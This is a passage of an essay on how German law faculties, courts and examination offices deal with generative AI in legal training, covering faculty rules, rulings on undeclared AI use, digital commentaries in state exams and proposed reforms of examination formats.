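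Law faculties' rules on AI differ widely. According to Hacker, Cologne and Münster prohibit using AI to produce seminar papers. Universität Tübingen's *Bearbeitervermerk „KI in Hausarbeiten“* permits it for finding literature and court decisions and for correcting language and formatting, but students must find the solution themselves. Universität Mannheim allows more, as long as the student's own contribution is not in question. Students there who adopt text, arguments or an outline from a model must mark the passage and record the prompt and the time. Universität des Saarlandes found no explicit rule on AI in the German Judiciary Act, the state's training law or its own regulations for the law course.

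A student who takes the outline for Anna's case from a chatbot and says so in a footnote may therefore have followed the rules in Mannheim and broken them in Tübingen. An employer who compares two grades for take-home papers can't tell which rules applied. The law faculty at Europa-Universität Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), however, has a single set of rules. Its *Richtlinie der Juristischen Fakultät zum Einsatz von KI-Werkzeugen in häuslichen Prüfungsleistungen* (2026) has bound students since February and covers everything from term papers to examination papers written at home.

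Such examination papers can affect the certificate, because the university part counts for 30 per cent of the first examination. Suppose half of a candidate's university mark comes from a paper written at home, and undeclared help raises that paper by four grade points, roughly the gap between co-written and unaided solutions in BenGER. The overall mark rises by 0.6 points (0.3 × 0.5 × 4), enough to turn an 8.40 into a 9.00. This is one more reason for employers to look at the state mark separately.

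### Undeclared use before the courts

Courts have treated undeclared AI text as cheating since at least November 2023. *Kein Zugang zu Masterstudium* (VG München, 2023) reports the case of an applicant for a master's course whose essay the court considered AI-generated. The court held that submitting it was an attempt to deceive, for which a university may refuse admission.

The harshest known outcome came in February 2026, when the administrative court in Kassel ruled on a bachelor's thesis in computer science and a take-home paper in administrative law. *Die künstliche Intelligenz schreibt sowieso mit* (Brandstädter, 2026) reports that both students failed and may not repeat the examination. According to Hochschule Stralsund (2026), the two judgments (7 K 2134/24.KS and 7 K 2515/25.KS) confirm that unauthorised AI use is serious deception and that a university may lawfully exclude a student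 for it. Hacker, writing in the same month, still described it as legally unsettled whether unmarked AI use is misconduct under existing examination rules. The rulings reduce that doubt where AI was not permitted, but they help less where the faculty has no clear rule, and Brandstädter reports that only a few universities have one.

Universities also have to prove the deception. Hacker cites an experiment by Armin Alimardani in which ten AI-written answers were mixed in with real students' criminal-law scripts, and no grader suspected any of them. Detection software has high error rates, and MMKH (2026), a service organisation for Hamburg's universities, advises teachers to be wary of it. Even a fairly good detector would flag many honest students' papers. If 20 of 200 papers came from a model, and the software flagged 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the other 180, it would flag 16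 papers correctly and nine wrongly, so more than a third of the students flagged would be innocent.

Severe penalties may deter some students, but as long as few are caught, a ban mainly disadvantages those who obey it. Hacker draws the same conclusion from the classroom experiment in Amsterdam, in which the group without ChatGPT finished last in both years.

### Supervised papers on a screen

The written papers of the state examinations still certify work that candidates do under supervision, whether they type it or write it by hand. Hacker reports that 99 per cent of trainees in Berlin and Brandenburg chose the electronic format in January 2024, and 97 per cent in North Rhine-Westphalia.

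Rhineland-Palatinate went furthest in October 2026, when it also put the statutes and commentaries for the second examination on screen. The digital library was part of the closed examination software. Trainees could try it from May 2025, and the state tested it in a mock examination a year later. Birgit Nennstiel, who heads the examination office, said in beck-aktuell's *Erstmals digitale Kommentare beim Juraexamen* (2026) that the aim was a more realistic examination, not an easier one. Helmut Martin, the state's justice minister, argued that printed commentaries hardly matter any more in many lawyers' daily work. Beck-aktuell belongs to the same group as C.H. Beck, the publisher that supplied the library, so its account is not independent.

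The examination is only partly realistic, because candidates search as they would at work but without a language model. Hacker cites a 2024 survey in which more than two thirds of law firms and legal departments used generative AI at least weekly. Databases are also becoming harder to separate from language models. C.H. Beck itself sells Beck-Noxtua, which combines its legal database with language models. Examination offices will have to check with every update that the library still only finds texts.

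### The Juristentag and the justice ministers

The Deutscher Juristentag, the national lawyers' congress, had as a main topic in Erfurt in September 2026 whether the examinations should stay as they are. The legal scholar Julian Krüper prepared a report of more than 100 pages. According to beck-aktuell's *Das fordert das Gutachten zur Reform der juristischen Ausbildung* (2026), Krüper finds that the goals of legal training are completely unclear. He says the syllabus is overloaded partly because each specialist field defends its own topics, and neither the universities nor the examination offices have much interest in change. Krüper wants the profession to agree on goals first and then choose material that helps students understand the subject.

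The congress adopted much of this. beck-aktuell's *Juristenausbildung soll grundlegend reformiert werden* (2026) reports that the congress voted to cut the examined material to a minimum, base the requirements on defined training goals and test understanding of the legal system instead of memorised detail. Critical judgement in dealing with AI is to be one of the goals. A proposal to make the universities responsible for the state examinations did not win a majority.

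Aly (2026), in *Wollen Sie eine Ausbildungsreform, Frau Ministerin?*, counts 56 resolutions and considers many of them declarations of principle without a plan. Some make concrete demands, such as shorter case facts, uniform grading criteria, and commentaries in the first examination as well, which several representatives of the examination offices opposed. The congress also confirmed by a large majority that the state examinations should remain the way into the regulated legal professions. The resolutions don't bind the legislature, and Aly calls on the federal justice minister to take the matter up.

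The justice ministers of the states, however, resolved in 2024 that legal training had proved itself and needed no fundamental reform. They relied on 90 interviews with students, trainees, teachers and practitioners in ten states, summarised in *Zukunft der volljuristischen Ausbildung* (Ausschuss zur Koordinierung der Juristenausbildung, 2026). Those interviewed agreed that lawyers need solid knowledge of the core subjects, command of legal method and the ability to work through complex facts to a sensible solution, and that the two examinations ensure this. Many warned against lowering the standard.

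The interviews are good evidence that lawyers trust the examinations, but weaker evidence that the trust is justified, because the practitioners had all succeeded in the system they were assessing. The interviews also took place before models could solve cases as well as they do now. The ministers have asked for a separate report on AI and digital skills in legal training, including any changes to the examinations. They were still waiting for it in June 2026, according to the Justizministerkonferenz's *Zukunft der volljuristischen Ausbildung* (2026).

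### Settling what to examine

In *Es gibt keine richtige Prüfung des Falschen* ("There is no right way to examine the wrong thing"), Sebastian Dötterl (2026) argues that the debate about AI graders should start with what the examination should measure and what makes a good lawyer. Someone must decide this first, whether a person or a model grades. In an earlier article, *Der Elefant im Raum*, Dötterl (2025) asked which knowledge and skills future lawyers will need once generative AI has changed their work.

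A standard formula from test theory supports the point. The correlation between grades and later job performance equals the correlation between the examined skill and that performance, multiplied by the square root of the grades' reliability. One paper had a reliability of .58 in Klein and Hart's American experiment, which would give the average of six papers a reliability of about .89. If the examined skill correlated at .40 with good legal work, a figure chosen for illustration, the grades would correlate with good work at .38 (.40 × √.89). Perfect grading would raise this only to .40. Testing a skill that correlates more strongly with good work, for example at .60, would raise it to .57 with the same imperfect grading.

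The .40 and the .60 are invented, and the real values would be hard to measure because lawyers with poor grades rarely become judges and there is no agreed scale for "good legal work". Fair grading still matters, because a candidate who fails by half a point through an examiner's carelessness is wronged even if grades predict well on average. But the calculation does suggest that better grading, by people or machines, cannot resolve the question about the examination's content that arises when models can pass it.

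### Papers with and without AI

*Juristisches Prüfen 2030* proposes using several kinds of examination side by side. The table lists these formats, as Hacker describes them, with what each could show and the arguments against it.

| Format | Permitted aids | What a good result shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional supervised paper | No databases or AI | The candidate can recall and apply the law alone | Resembles daily work less and less |
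| Hybrid examination | Selected databases, no language models | The candidate finds and analyses many issues quickly | The database has to stay free of AI functions |
| AI examination | All digital tools, under supervision | The candidate can direct and check a model on hard cases | The model may do most of the work |
| AI-assisted paper with oral examination | All tools, at home | The candidate understands and can defend the paper | Examiners see who is in front of them |

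The two main arguments for keeping the conventional written exam are that students who have never built a legal argument themselves cannot judge whether a model's argument is sound, and that lawyers will still have to think without a screen in hearings and client meetings. Hacker therefore recommends AI-free courses first and AI courses later. The first argument is plausible but largely untested, since experiments on learning with AI have been short and their results conflict. A simpler reason is that only an unaided exam guarantees that all the work is the candidate's own.

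Supporters of an AI examination reply that the state should test the work lawyers do. The professors would make the cases longer and harder to compensate for the help. The cases would have to be harder than BenGER's, because people without legal training solved some of those well enough to pass with AI help. Examiners would have to run the newest models on each case beforehand and award a pass only for work that goes beyond the models' answers. The examination office would have to provide the same model to everyone, or candidates could buy an advantage.

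Oral examinations make it harder for candidates to submit work they do not understand. But in North Rhine-Westphalia, women and people with a migration background were at a much larger disadvantage in the oral part than in the written papers. Giving oral examinations more weight could therefore protect the certificate against undeclared AI use but also make it less fair.

Open-book papers are another possibility, and they have support. Kaulbach reports in *Prüfungsformate in der Rechtswissenschaft* that, in a vote on reforming the law course, an absolute majority wanted other forms of examination alongside timed papers. Open-book papers would reduce memorisation, as would allowing commentaries in the first examination, but neither measure tests whether a candidate can deal with AI.

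The examination office could also test that skill without giving candidates access to a model. It could hand every candidate the same AI-written solution to Anna's case, with several errors and one sound but unusual argument, and ask for a corrected version with reasons. Hacker recommends such exercises for teaching. In a supervised exam, they would test the critical judgement that the Juristentag wants, and candidates would have to make the corrections themselves. Including an invented court decision among the errors would be fair only if candidates could look it up in a database, which the digital library in Rhineland-Palatinate could provide.
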